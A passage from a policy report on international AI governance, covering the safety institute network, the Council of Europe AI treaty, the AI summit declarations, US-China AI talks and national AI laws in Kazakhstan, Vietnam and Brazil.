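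### Why China is outside

The British announcement does not explain why China is not a member. This is partly because the United States and its partners started the network, after agreeing in Seoul to cooperate on the science of AI safety in a statement that China did not sign. China also had no single institute to send. A group of Chinese research organisations presented a joint counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, only in February 2025.

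Trust is a harder problem. To test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, testers have to write down what a useful answer would contain, and governments are reluctant to show such material to a rival. But most of the network's published work doesn't raise this problem. The Mandarin part of the second test, for example, covered subjects like plagiarism and tax evasion, and a Chinese institute could have checked the answers without learning any secrets.

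An invitation to China looks unlikely under present American policy. NIST says that CAISI will use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests", and China would use them to advocate for its own.

China is not in the network, but members can still test its open-weight models, which anyone can download. CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. Without China, the network lacks the cooperation of Chinese developers, who could give testers access to unreleased systems and fix the faults that testers found. Countries that rely on cheap Chinese models have the most to lose from this. Kenya is the only network member that has also signed the Shanghai agreement.

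### What the Council of Europe treaty requires

The Council of Europe has 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. It began studying an AI treaty in 2019. According to the Council of Europe, its members drafted the text with the EU and 11 other states: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. The treaty is called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for short, and the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reprint it in full. The treaty's definition of an AI system follows the OECD's almost word for word, so a binding text already uses some of the OECD's non-binding work.

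The treaty covers AI that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Suppose a welfare office uses an AI system to decide whose benefits to stop. Under Articles 14 to 16, the state would need measures to ensure that the office assesses the system's risks and keeps records on it. People who lose their benefits would have to get enough information to contest the decision, and be able to complain to an authority. Where appropriate, the state would also have to require tests before the office first used the system. If the office put a chatbot on its website, the state would have to seek to ensure that visitors knew they were talking to a machine.

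Governments must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that they think incompatible with human rights. The treaty itself bans nothing.

Most of the treaty's articles oblige a state to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a country whose laws already meet the requirements need not change them. Many duties apply only "as appropriate". This flexibility makes it hard to say when a state has broken the treaty, but some duties are definite. Each party must have at least one independent oversight body with enough powers, expertise and money to do its work. Each party must also report to the others within two years of joining, and regularly after that.

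The parties will meet as a conference, which can discuss these reports and make recommendations but cannot fine anyone. States must settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and the treaty gives no court the power to decide them. A party can leave with a little over three months' notice, whereas a member of WAICO has to wait at least a year.

### Exemptions, and the choice on private companies

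States do not have to apply the treaty to AI activities that protect their national security interests, though these activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. The treaty does not cover military matters at all. If an intelligence agency chose people for surveillance using the same kind of software as the welfare office, its government could claim the national security exemption, and outsiders would find it hard to check that claim.

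Research is mostly exempt as well. The treaty does not apply to systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company can therefore develop a very powerful model internally without being covered, provided the testing poses no risk of such interference. The negotiators were thinking mainly of machines that make decisions about people, and the treaty does much less to address the loss-of-control risks that worry the UN panel.

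Private companies were the hardest subject in the negotiations, because the United States and some other governments did not want the treaty to bind firms in the same way as public authorities. Under the compromise in Article 3, a state must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, it can either apply the treaty's main principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. It must announce its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time.

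Three signatories have announced a choice so far, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch treaty database. Norway and the EU will apply the obligations to private companies, the EU through its AI Act, adopted in 2024. Ukraine chose other measures. This second option still requires a government to act, but "appropriate" measures could mean a detailed law or a voluntary code. The difference could determine whether a bank customer refused a loan by an AI system has anyone to complain to.

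### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The EU is the treaty's only party, according to the Council of Europe, which keeps the official record. The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026), and the Dutch database records the same date. Magliveras wrote in August 2026 that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed the treaty and that none had ratified it. The claim about ratification is right only in the narrow sense that the EU is not a state.

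Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June, according to the Council of Europe. The Dutch database still listed 21 signatures and one ratification in late October.

| Group | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Council of Europe members | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
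| Other states | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay |
| International organisation | European Union (ratified) |

Magliveras's other figure also needs context. The Council of Europe's 46 members and the 11 other states that helped draft the treaty make 57 eligible states, and 20 of them (35%) have signed. The 57 include the 27 EU countries, which have not signed because the EU acts for them on this subject. Counting them as covered raises the share to 47 of 57. The remaining ten are Argentina, Australia, Azerbaijan, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico, Monaco, Peru, Serbia and Türkiye.

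The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Four more signatories must ratify, at least three of them from the first row of the table. The treaty would then take effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. For example, if the last of the four ratified in December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027.

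That is very unlikely to happen so soon. Switzerland signed in March 2025, and its government is preparing a law to carry out the treaty, with rules on transparency, data protection, discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. The federal communications office, OFCOM, expects to consult the public on the draft only in spring 2027, and parliament will have to debate it after that. The United States signed under President Biden, but it is unlikely to ratify the treaty while the Trump administration is in office, because the administration opposes binding international rules on AI.

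Ratification was easier for the EU because it already had the AI Act. The EU still took about 20 months from signature to ratify the Council of Europe treaty, while China took 113 days to ratify the Shanghai agreement. The European Parliament had to consent, and it voted 455 to 101 in favor, with 74 abstentions, according to its legislative record. Each treaty now has one ratification, from one of its main sponsors.

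### More members or heavier duties

| | OECD partnership | Safety institute network | Council of Europe treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can join | OECD countries, and others that support the principles and win approval | Governments that the existing members accept | Council of Europe members, the EU and states that helped with the drafting; others later, by invitation |
| Size | 44 countries | 10 members | 21 signatories, 1 ratification |
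| Legal duties | None | None | Measures to protect people's rights, independent oversight, regular reports |
| Main output | Principles, research, policy databases | Testing methods, joint tests | None until it enters into force |

One would expect a body that requires little of its members to attract many, and the OECD partnership and the treaty fit this pattern reasonably well. More than twice as many countries belong to the partnership as have signed the treaty. A state takes on few duties by signing the treaty. The real duties begin with ratification, and none of the 20 signatories has ratified it so far.

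The treaty's drafters also accepted a somewhat weaker text to gain members. Without the exemption for national security and the choice of how to cover private companies, the United States and Britain might not have signed. So far the concessions have brought signatures but no ratifications from the governments that wanted them. They may also have weakened protection for people in countries that would have accepted a stricter text. However, a purely European treaty would have added little to the EU's AI Act, and a state that starts with the weaker option on companies can move to the stronger one just by making a declaration.

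The safety institute network does not fit the pattern, because it is the smallest of the three yet places no legal duties on anyone. The need for skilled staff and a certain amount of trust limits its size. A government can sign a declaration quickly, but to contribute much to a joint test it needs people who can, for example, check several hundred answers in Telugu. A bigger network could cover more languages and models, but it would have more trouble agreeing on how to mark the answers, which was already difficult with nine participants.

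WAICO has open membership and places light duties on its members. Unlike the Council of Europe treaty, it does not give citizens of member countries a right to complain about a decision made by AI.

### Were poorer countries only rule-takers?

Chinese officials and many developing countries complain that rich states write the rules on AI and expect other countries to follow them. Diplomats call those other countries "rule-takers".

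The membership lists partly support the complaint. Senegal is the only African country in the OECD partnership, and Kenya is the only one in the safety institute network. No African state has signed or helped draft the Council of Europe treaty. By contrast, 13 African states signed the Shanghai agreement. The OECD's members also settled the AI Principles before most outsiders had a chance to comment, so a country that adopts them now accepts a finished text.

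But several non-Western countries have had more than a token role. India co-founded the partnership and hosted the meeting at which it merged with the OECD's work. Serbia, which belongs to neither the OECD nor the EU, hosted the partnership's ministers in December 2024. Singapore has probably done more than any other member to shape the network's joint tests. Its institute helped lead the first, led the second and ran half of the third, using its own open-source testing platform, Moonshot.

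Singapore is also one of the richest countries in the world, so its record can't refute a complaint about poverty, and Kenya's is more relevant. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which examines evaluation projects in Africa, classifies Kenya's part in the second joint test as "extractive collaboration". Kenyan staff checked the answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis of them, but Singapore had chosen the models and built the tools, and Kenya had no documented right to repeat the evaluation for itself.

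This is a fair description of who controlled the test, but "extractive" is a strong word for it. The participating institutes discussed the harm categories together, and their discussions changed how they marked unclear answers. According to Vij and colleagues, only Australia and Japan ran tests of their own alongside Singapore's. Canada, France and South Korea mostly checked answers, as Kenya did, and few people would call them exploited. But those three countries could afford to run such a test alone, and Kenya might find that much harder.

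Kenya's role grew in the third test. Its team wrote ten fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools the agents needed for them. These made up about an eighth of the fraud tasks, and most of the rest came from existing public collections. Singapore still ran the agents and led the analysis.

Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay all took part in negotiating the Council of Europe treaty, so it is hard to describe them as rule-takers, but of these Latin American countries only Uruguay has signed. Countries that did not take part are in a much weaker position. Ghana and Bangladesh, for example, cannot sign, though the Council of Europe may invite them to join once the treaty is in force if every existing party agrees. They would then have to accept the text as it stands, because the treaty allows no reservations except a limited one for federal states.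 As parties they could propose amendments, but any other party could block them.

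## AI summits and direct talks between the United States and China

Governments can also make commitments on AI without joining an organisation. Four summits between 2023 and 2026, in Britain, South Korea, France and India, each produced a declaration with no membership, fees or legal duties attached. The United States and China both signed the first and the fourth. In September 2026 the two countries agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, but they have published only a few sentences about either.

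### Four summits and four texts

The summits have no secretariat, budget or membership rules. Each host invites the guests and leads the drafting, so the priorities can change completely from one summit to the next.

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its declaration was supported by 28 countries and the European Union, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The declaration focused on "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models, which the signatories said could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed that companies developing these models have a particularly strong responsibility to make them safe, including by testing them, according to the text published by Digital Watch. Governments promised to identify shared risks and develop policies based on them, along with better testing tools.

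The AI Seoul Summit produced two main texts in May 2024. Ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement the next day, according to the Australian department's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The United States signed both texts, and China signed neither. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists nearly the same countries as the Bletchley Declaration, but without China, Brazil and Ireland, and with Mexico and New Zealand added.

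The ministers in Seoul made the most specific promise of the series, which was to work out shared thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*). Their examples included a model that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, separately promised to set their own thresholds.

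France widened the summit agenda in February 2025. Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) lists five themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. It counts 58 countries, including China, as signatories to the summit's statement. The United States and Britain did not sign. Later counts are slightly higher. Climate Action lists 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, while HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives a total of 64.

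Both of them endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later, as did China. The declaration was expected on Friday, 20 February 2026, but came out late on Saturday, according to Fortune (2026). Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it. Vikaspedia (2026), an Indian government information portal, later gave a total of 91. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

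### Why the United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris

The two governments seem to have had nearly opposite reasons. A British spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the statement but found it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not adequately address "harder questions around national security".

This objection had some basis. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) covers only civilian AI, as the earlier declarations did, but civilian models can also help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Seoul ministers had addressed such dangers in detail, but the Paris statement contains no thresholds.

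Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry, and warned other governments against technology partnerships with authoritarian states. His speech did not formally explain why the United States refused to sign the summit's statement, but parts of the statement were plainly unwelcome to the new administration. Signatories wanted to avoid concentration in the AI market, which American companies dominate, and to promote coordination in international governance. The words "inclusive" and "sustainable" in the title were probably unwelcome too, since Donald Trump had just ended federal diversity programmes and ordered the country's withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement.

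The New Delhi text was easier for Washington to accept. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) describes seven pillars, including wider access to AI resources, economic growth, science, and secure and trusted systems. None of them is global governance, which had been one of the five themes in Paris. Concern about AI's energy use remains, but under the heading of efficiency. NewsX (2026) reports a strong emphasis on national sovereignty. This suited both China and the American delegation, though they mean different things by sovereignty.

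Britain's decision to sign the New Delhi declaration is harder to explain. According to Daily Sabah, the declaration contained no concrete commitments, so it can hardly have resolved Britain's complaint about a lack of practical clarity. Britain may have cared more about siding with the United States than it admitted in 2025, when its officials denied following the American lead. It may also have decided that refusing to sign a second time would achieve nothing.

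### Did more signatures mean weaker promises?

All four texts address the safety of AI systems in some way, so it is reasonable to compare them by what governments agreed about testing the most advanced models.

| Summit | Signatories | United States | China | On testing the most advanced models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Developers have a special responsibility to test; governments will improve testing tools |
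| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Governments will define shared thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 to 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | Signatories note the earlier voluntary commitments |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 at first, later 91, including organisations | Yes | Yes | Voluntary measures and shared resources only |

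The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the promise on testing weakened after Seoul. The Seoul text was the most specific of the four, had the fewest signatories, and was the only one China did not sign. The OECD partnership and the Council of Europe treaty fit the same pattern.

However, four summits are too few to show that longer lists of signatories caused the weaker content, and other things changed at the same time. France wanted a summit about investment and the public interest, and India wanted one about development. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the New Delhi summit as a decisive shift from hazards to spreading AI's benefits. The American government also changed between the Seoul and Paris summits. If Britain had hosted all four summits and the Biden administration had stayed in office, the texts might have remained specific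 even with more signatories.

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm, so a summit that includes both countries does not have to produce a vague declaration. A vague declaration also does not guarantee that everyone will sign, as the Paris summit showed.

At Seoul, governments promised to prepare proposals for shared thresholds, but the Paris summit passed about nine months later without any. Several companies did publish their own safety frameworks. The most durable results of the early summits were the International AI Safety Report, which came out of Bletchley, and the safety institute network, which came out of Seoul. Both needed continuing work by experts and depended little on how many governments had signed a declaration.

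### How the direct talks began

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Their officials held only one round, in Geneva in May 2024. In November 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi revived the idea in May 2026, when they agreed at a summit in Beijing to launch AI talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' differing accounts of the summit and found a "mutually useful ambiguity". Both used the phrase "strategic stability", but Washington promoted business deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine for the whole relationship.

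Trade negotiators took over the AI talks between the United States and China. Fudan University notes that diplomats and science officials ran the talks under Biden, and says a practical reason for the change was that the trade teams already met often. It expected the new talks to focus more on trade questions such as export controls. But according to Huxiu's *中美建立AI对话机制背景* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that controls on chip exports to China were not on the agenda in September.

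Trump and Xi agreed on the talks in May, two months before countries began signing the WAICO agreement. The dates therefore do not support a claim by Chinese state media and commentators, reported by Asia Times, that Washington wanted to discuss AI because China had just formed partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai. Those 28 are evidently the states that signed the agreement alongside China on its first day.

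Huxiu's own suggestion is more plausible. On 18 September, CNN reported that an American military analyst had used an AI chatbot that spring to examine information about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. In Huxiu's retelling, aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's Foreign Ministry said it was unaware of the matter.

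Two days after the CNN report, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Greer and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in New York for eight hours. Neither government has linked the ship to the incident channel. Officials had been planning AI talks for months, so the near miss cannot have prompted the talks, but it may have made an incident channel seem more urgent.

### What the two governments put in writing

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that he urged safeguards on AI at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. On the last day of the visit, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement. Hours later the White House published a fact sheet with two commitments on AI, and China published its own version on 26 September. There is still no jointly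 signed text.

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical versions. Both describe a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American version says the next exchange will take place "by" November, and the Chinese version says "in" November. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese version calls it AI throughout. The two governments could easily disagree about what they promised to do, since their accounts already differ on what to call the subject.

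The incident channel has larger gaps. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Huxiu adds that the two sides had not settled who decides when an incident is a serious threat to national security, and that China had not named an official to run its end. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing might want an immediate call, while Washington might treat it as a crime for the police or might not yet know about it. Agreeing in advance on which incidents qualify would reduce the delay, but it would also oblige each government to admit to embarrassing failures.

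### What officials said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the summit of Asia-Pacific economies. That day Trump told the leaders at the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi called on the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. A day later Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026) reports that he said he and Xi had agreed to work out common safety measures.

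Trump's two statements are compatible if the guardrails apply only to the United States and China, but he did not say what the guardrails would be.

Bessent went further on 20 November, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government included this in a written statement after the talks, and Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026) notes that neither has explained how it would work.

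| Point | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Regular AI dialogue | In writing, September | In writing, September |
| Channel for AI incidents | In writing, September | In writing, September |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump, spoken, November | Xi urged the two countries to address security risks |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent, spoken, November | General support for human control of AI |

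The 2024 nuclear understanding was narrower but firmer, because it concerned one decision and both governments included it in their written accounts. Bessent's version would cover everything from launching a missile to choosing which supply truck to repair. The word "involved" is also weak, because an officer who approves a hundred computer-generated targets in an hour is involved in each decision, and so was the analyst who first believed the report about the cargo ship. A second person with the time and authority to check stopped that operation.

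China's phrase "human control" is just as open to interpretation. Xi had already told Trump in September that AI should remain "always under human control" (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). The phrase could mean a technical requirement that people be able to shut a system down, a rule for armed forces, or the Chinese state's authority over its AI companies.

### Does a deal between two countries matter more than a membership list?

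The argument for putting direct talks first is that the United States and China hold most of the technology, including most of the computing power that the UN panel counted. A limit that both countries accepted would cover nearly every company able to build the most advanced models, while a limit accepted only by WAICO's 37 other signatories would cover hardly any. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in September that stricter regulation of the most advanced AI would require the two countries to cooperate, though he also wants to stop China from becoming the dominant AI power.

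Direct talks can also cover military AI, whereas the summit declarations, WAICO's functions and the UN panel are all confined to civilian AI. A mistake like the one about the cargo ship could start a fight between two armed forces, and a declaration with 91 signatories would do nothing to stop it. Two officials who know each other and have a working phone line would be more useful in such a crisis.

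A hotline for AI incidents would be most valuable when relations are bad, but it helps only if the other side answers, and China has refused military contact at such times. China suspended several military talks in 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

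Part of the opposing case is that such a deal is easy to abandon. The Biden-era dialogue ended after one meeting without anyone having to withdraw from it. WAICO members must give notice before leaving, and even a non-binding body like the OECD partnership has staff who will arrange the next meeting. The new dialogue depends on two presidents and their trade teams, so a quarrel over tariffs could end it. The disputes over AI chips and export controls were unresolved in November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). But the talks did survive a serious dispute in September. Huxiu reports that on 8 September American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through "distillation", or training one model on another's answers. China objected but still took part in the talks.

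Countries outside the dialogue have no vote in it and no right to know what the two sides discuss. Fortune reported that many participants in New Delhi had hoped for a way for middle powers to shape AI and to stop a few American and Chinese companies from taking most of the benefits. The direct talks do not provide one. A bargain between the United States and China could leave other countries worse off, for example if each agreed to tolerate the other's restrictions on exports to third countries. There is no sign of such a bargain, but outsiders would probably learn of one only afterwards.

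The United States and China also need other countries for some agreements. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so a serious incident could begin in a country that has no access to their direct channel. A limit on computing power would be hard to enforce without the Netherlands, which makes chip-printing machines.

Beijing presents UN governance of AI and direct talks with Washington as compatible. On 28 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China wanted the UN to play a central role in AI governance and was also ready to continue its dialogue with the United States, Xinhua reported. This position lets China deal with the United States as an equal while speaking for developing countries. The Trump administration is prepared to discuss risks with China but rejects global rules, so for Washington the direct talks are closer to a substitute for UN governance.

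Nuclear diplomacy suggests that direct talks between rival powers can lead to a wider agreement. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Their agreement made the treaty possible. Countries without nuclear weapons then pressed for changes, and the final text included a commitment to pursue disarmament that the first drafts lacked.

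The direct talks on AI have not come close to that stage. The two governments have agreed to keep talking and to set up a channel, but have not defined the channel's purpose. The first view is right that the United States and China could do the most to limit dangerous AI, but they have not yet made the agreement it describes.

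## What membership has changed in national AI rules

There is no sign so far that WAICO has changed an AI law in Kazakhstan, Vietnam, Brazil or Serbia. Kazakhstan and Vietnam passed their laws before they signed the Shanghai agreement, and the Brazilian Senate passed its bill before China had even proposed the organisation. Serbia is drafting a law because the European Union wants one. All four texts resemble the EU's AI Act, although none of these countries belongs to the EU. The OECD and other older bodies have had more time to influence their members, but the available studies mostly measure how similar national AI policies are, and that similarity can have many causes.

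### Three tests of influence

If a country joins an international body and a year later passes an AI law that fits the body's aims, membership may have caused the law, or the government may have been planning it before it joined. Tests of timing, content and mechanism help to tell which.

Timing is the easiest test to check. The government must have written the rule after joining the body, or at least after the body had published something to follow. To pass the content test, a provision should match the body's text closely enough that coincidence is unlikely, for example because both contain the same unusual detail. A mechanism is a way the body could have influenced the rule, such as money, training, a model law that drafters can copy or a legal duty to comply.

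A rule can easily pass one of these tests by accident. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), a study of the public lists that governments keep of their AI systems, explains that similarity proves little because governments face the same administrative problems, draw on widely circulated norms, and have a limited vocabulary for describing AI. To show how a policy spread, researchers need evidence of a link between the governments, such as a borrowed template, technical assistance, shared professional networks, or a record of what the drafters decided.

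Kazakhstan and Vietnam both require AI-generated images and video to carry a hidden machine-readable mark and, at least in some cases, a visible notice. The EU's AI Act and Chinese rules that took effect in September 2025 impose the same two duties, so the pairing alone does not show where Kazakhstan or Vietnam got the idea. Vietnam's division of the duties is more informative. Like the EU, it makes the company that provides the system responsible for the hidden mark and the organisation that uses the system responsible for the visible notice.

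The table gives the position of each country's law or bill at the latest date for which its status is known.

| Country | Signed the Shanghai agreement | Law or bill | Status | Clearest foreign source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | 16 July 2026 | Law on Artificial Intelligence | Adopted 17 November 2025, in force since 18 January 2026 | EU AI Act, for the list of bans |
| Vietnam | 31 July 2026 | Law on Artificial Intelligence | Adopted 10 December 2025, in force since 1 March 2026 | EU AI Act |
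| Brazil | 16 July 2026 | Bill 2338/2023 | Passed by the Senate on 10 December 2024, no date for a vote in the lower house (August 2026) | EU AI Act, for the risk classes |
| Serbia | 16 July 2026 | Planned AI law | Working version only (October 2026) | EU AI Act |

### Kazakhstan: a law older than both memberships

*Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* (Khamidullina and Greshnikov, 2026) describes Kazakhstan's law as the first dedicated AI act in the Eurasian Economic Union, a Russian-led trade bloc. President Tokayev signed it eight months before the Shanghai agreement and seven months before Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, so the law can't be credited to either camp.

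The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sorts AI systems in two ways. The first is by the effect of a failure. If a minimal-risk system failed, its users would barely be affected, while a high-risk system's failure could cause an emergency or seriously damage defence, the economy or people's lives. Owners classify their own systems. They must manage the risks throughout a system's life and review them at least once a year.

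The law also sorts systems by autonomy. A person always makes the final choice with a low-autonomy system and can correct or cancel the decisions of a medium-autonomy one, but nobody can do so with a highly autonomous system. This last category is the most worrying, but the law leaves the rules for it, including what owners must do, to other legislation.

The list of bans in Kazakhstan's AI law is close to the EU's. It forbids systems that manipulate people into harmful decisions, exploit weaknesses such as age or disability, score people on their social behaviour, or use biometric data to infer race or political views in order to discriminate. But it allows social scoring whenever another Kazakh law provides for it, an exception the EU act does not contain. Developers may train models on a copyrighted work unless its owner has objected in machine-readable form, an approach the EU adopted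 in 2019. Kazakhstan's drafters did not simply copy the EU act, which has no counterpart to the Kazakh law's autonomy classes.

China had not published a charter for WAICO when Tokayev signed the law, so Kazakhstan had no text to prepare for, even if it already expected to join. Li Qiang had proposed the body four months earlier, in July 2025.

Membership could still affect Kazakhstan's AI rules in the future. Under Article 2, treaties that Kazakhstan has ratified take precedence over the AI law. If Kazakhstan ratified the Shanghai agreement, the agreement would outrank the law, but this would have little effect because the agreement hardly regulates what companies or ministries do with AI. The effect would be larger only if WAICO later made binding rules and those rules counted as treaty obligations in Kazakh law.

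Other foreign influence is easier to find. The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Advances Human-Centered AI With New Law, Governance Program, and UNESCO Assessment* describes the law alongside a training programme, AI Governance 500, and an assessment involving UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. Almost every state is a member of UNESCO, so it is as open as WAICO aims to be. It already has a text on AI ethics and staff to help governments use it.

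### Vietnam: an EU-style law and a misleading date

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence takes many of its concepts from the EU act, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*. Chinese influence might have seemed likely, since Vietnam is a one-party state on China's border. Le (2026), in *Vietnam’s New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control*, also finds that the law draws on the EU act, and quotes a Vietnamese official, Tran Van Son, who said it was safer than South Korea's basic framework and promoted development as strongly as Japan's.

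Tran's comparison shows which countries Vietnam wants to be measured against. It is weaker evidence of which foreign laws the drafters worked from, because an official speaking to foreign investors has good reasons to mention Japan and few to mention China. The structure of the law is better evidence, and most of it resembles EU rules. The law sets three risk levels and requires providers to classify their systems before putting them into use, according to VietnamPlus, the state news agency's website.

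Existing systems in health care, education and finance have a grace period of 18 months, ending on 1 September 2027. All other existing systems have 12 months, ending on 1 March 2027 (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

Vietnam's secondary rules show how the timing test can mislead. A government decision listing 46 AI systems took effect on 15 August 2026, two weeks after Vietnam signed the Shanghai agreement. But the decision fills in details of a law Vietnam had passed the previous December, and its transition periods, as listed by the law firm Morrison Foerster, match those in the law. An implementing decree had already taken effect on 1 May. The relevant date is when officials settled the text, which is often months before it becomes binding.

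### Brazil: a stalled bill and faster regulators

Brazil's bill is the oldest of the four texts and has been stuck the longest. A temporary Senate committee approved a revised version on 5 December 2024 (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024, *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*). The full Senate passed it unanimously five days later and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house.

The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, agreed on a plan to vote on 27 May 2026, but no vote took place that day. On 9 June, Motta said that the text was still being written and first needed an understanding with the Senate, according to Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. The Brazilian law firm TozziniFreire reported on 21 August, in *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), that there was still no date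 for a vote. It attributed the delay to political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the approaching October elections.

Under Brazil's constitution, only the executive can propose new administrative structures, so the government sent Congress a second bill in December 2025 to set up a national system for AI regulation. According to Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil's AI Act*, Congress must combine the two bills, and the main bill must return to the Senate if the Chamber makes significant changes.

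The Senate's text sorts AI by risk, as the EU act does. Medical diagnosis and border control count as high-risk, and the bill bans systems of "excessive risk" such as autonomous weapons, according to the company blog Brownpipe. The senators left social media algorithms off the high-risk list, which was controversial. Their most distinctive provision would make developers of commercial AI pay for the protected works they train on, which is stricter than the rules in the EU, Japan or the United States, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil A.I. Copyright Law Could Deter Investment, Critics Warn*. Technology companies say this would drive training abroad, while artists say they will never be paid without it. The dispute is domestic, and no international AI body asked Brazil for such a rule.

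Brazilian regulators have acted before the law is in place. The medical council adopted rules on 11 February 2026 that forbid AI systems from giving patients a diagnosis directly. The data protection authority has three companies in a regulatory sandbox, where firms can test products under its supervision.

One of these measures came two weeks after Brazil signed the Shanghai agreement. On 30 July 2026, the securities regulator created a financial technology division whose tasks include guidelines on advanced computing. The measure meets the timing test but not the other two. Nothing in TozziniFreire's account connects it with WAICO, and two weeks is hardly enough time for a regulator to design a new division in response to a treaty.

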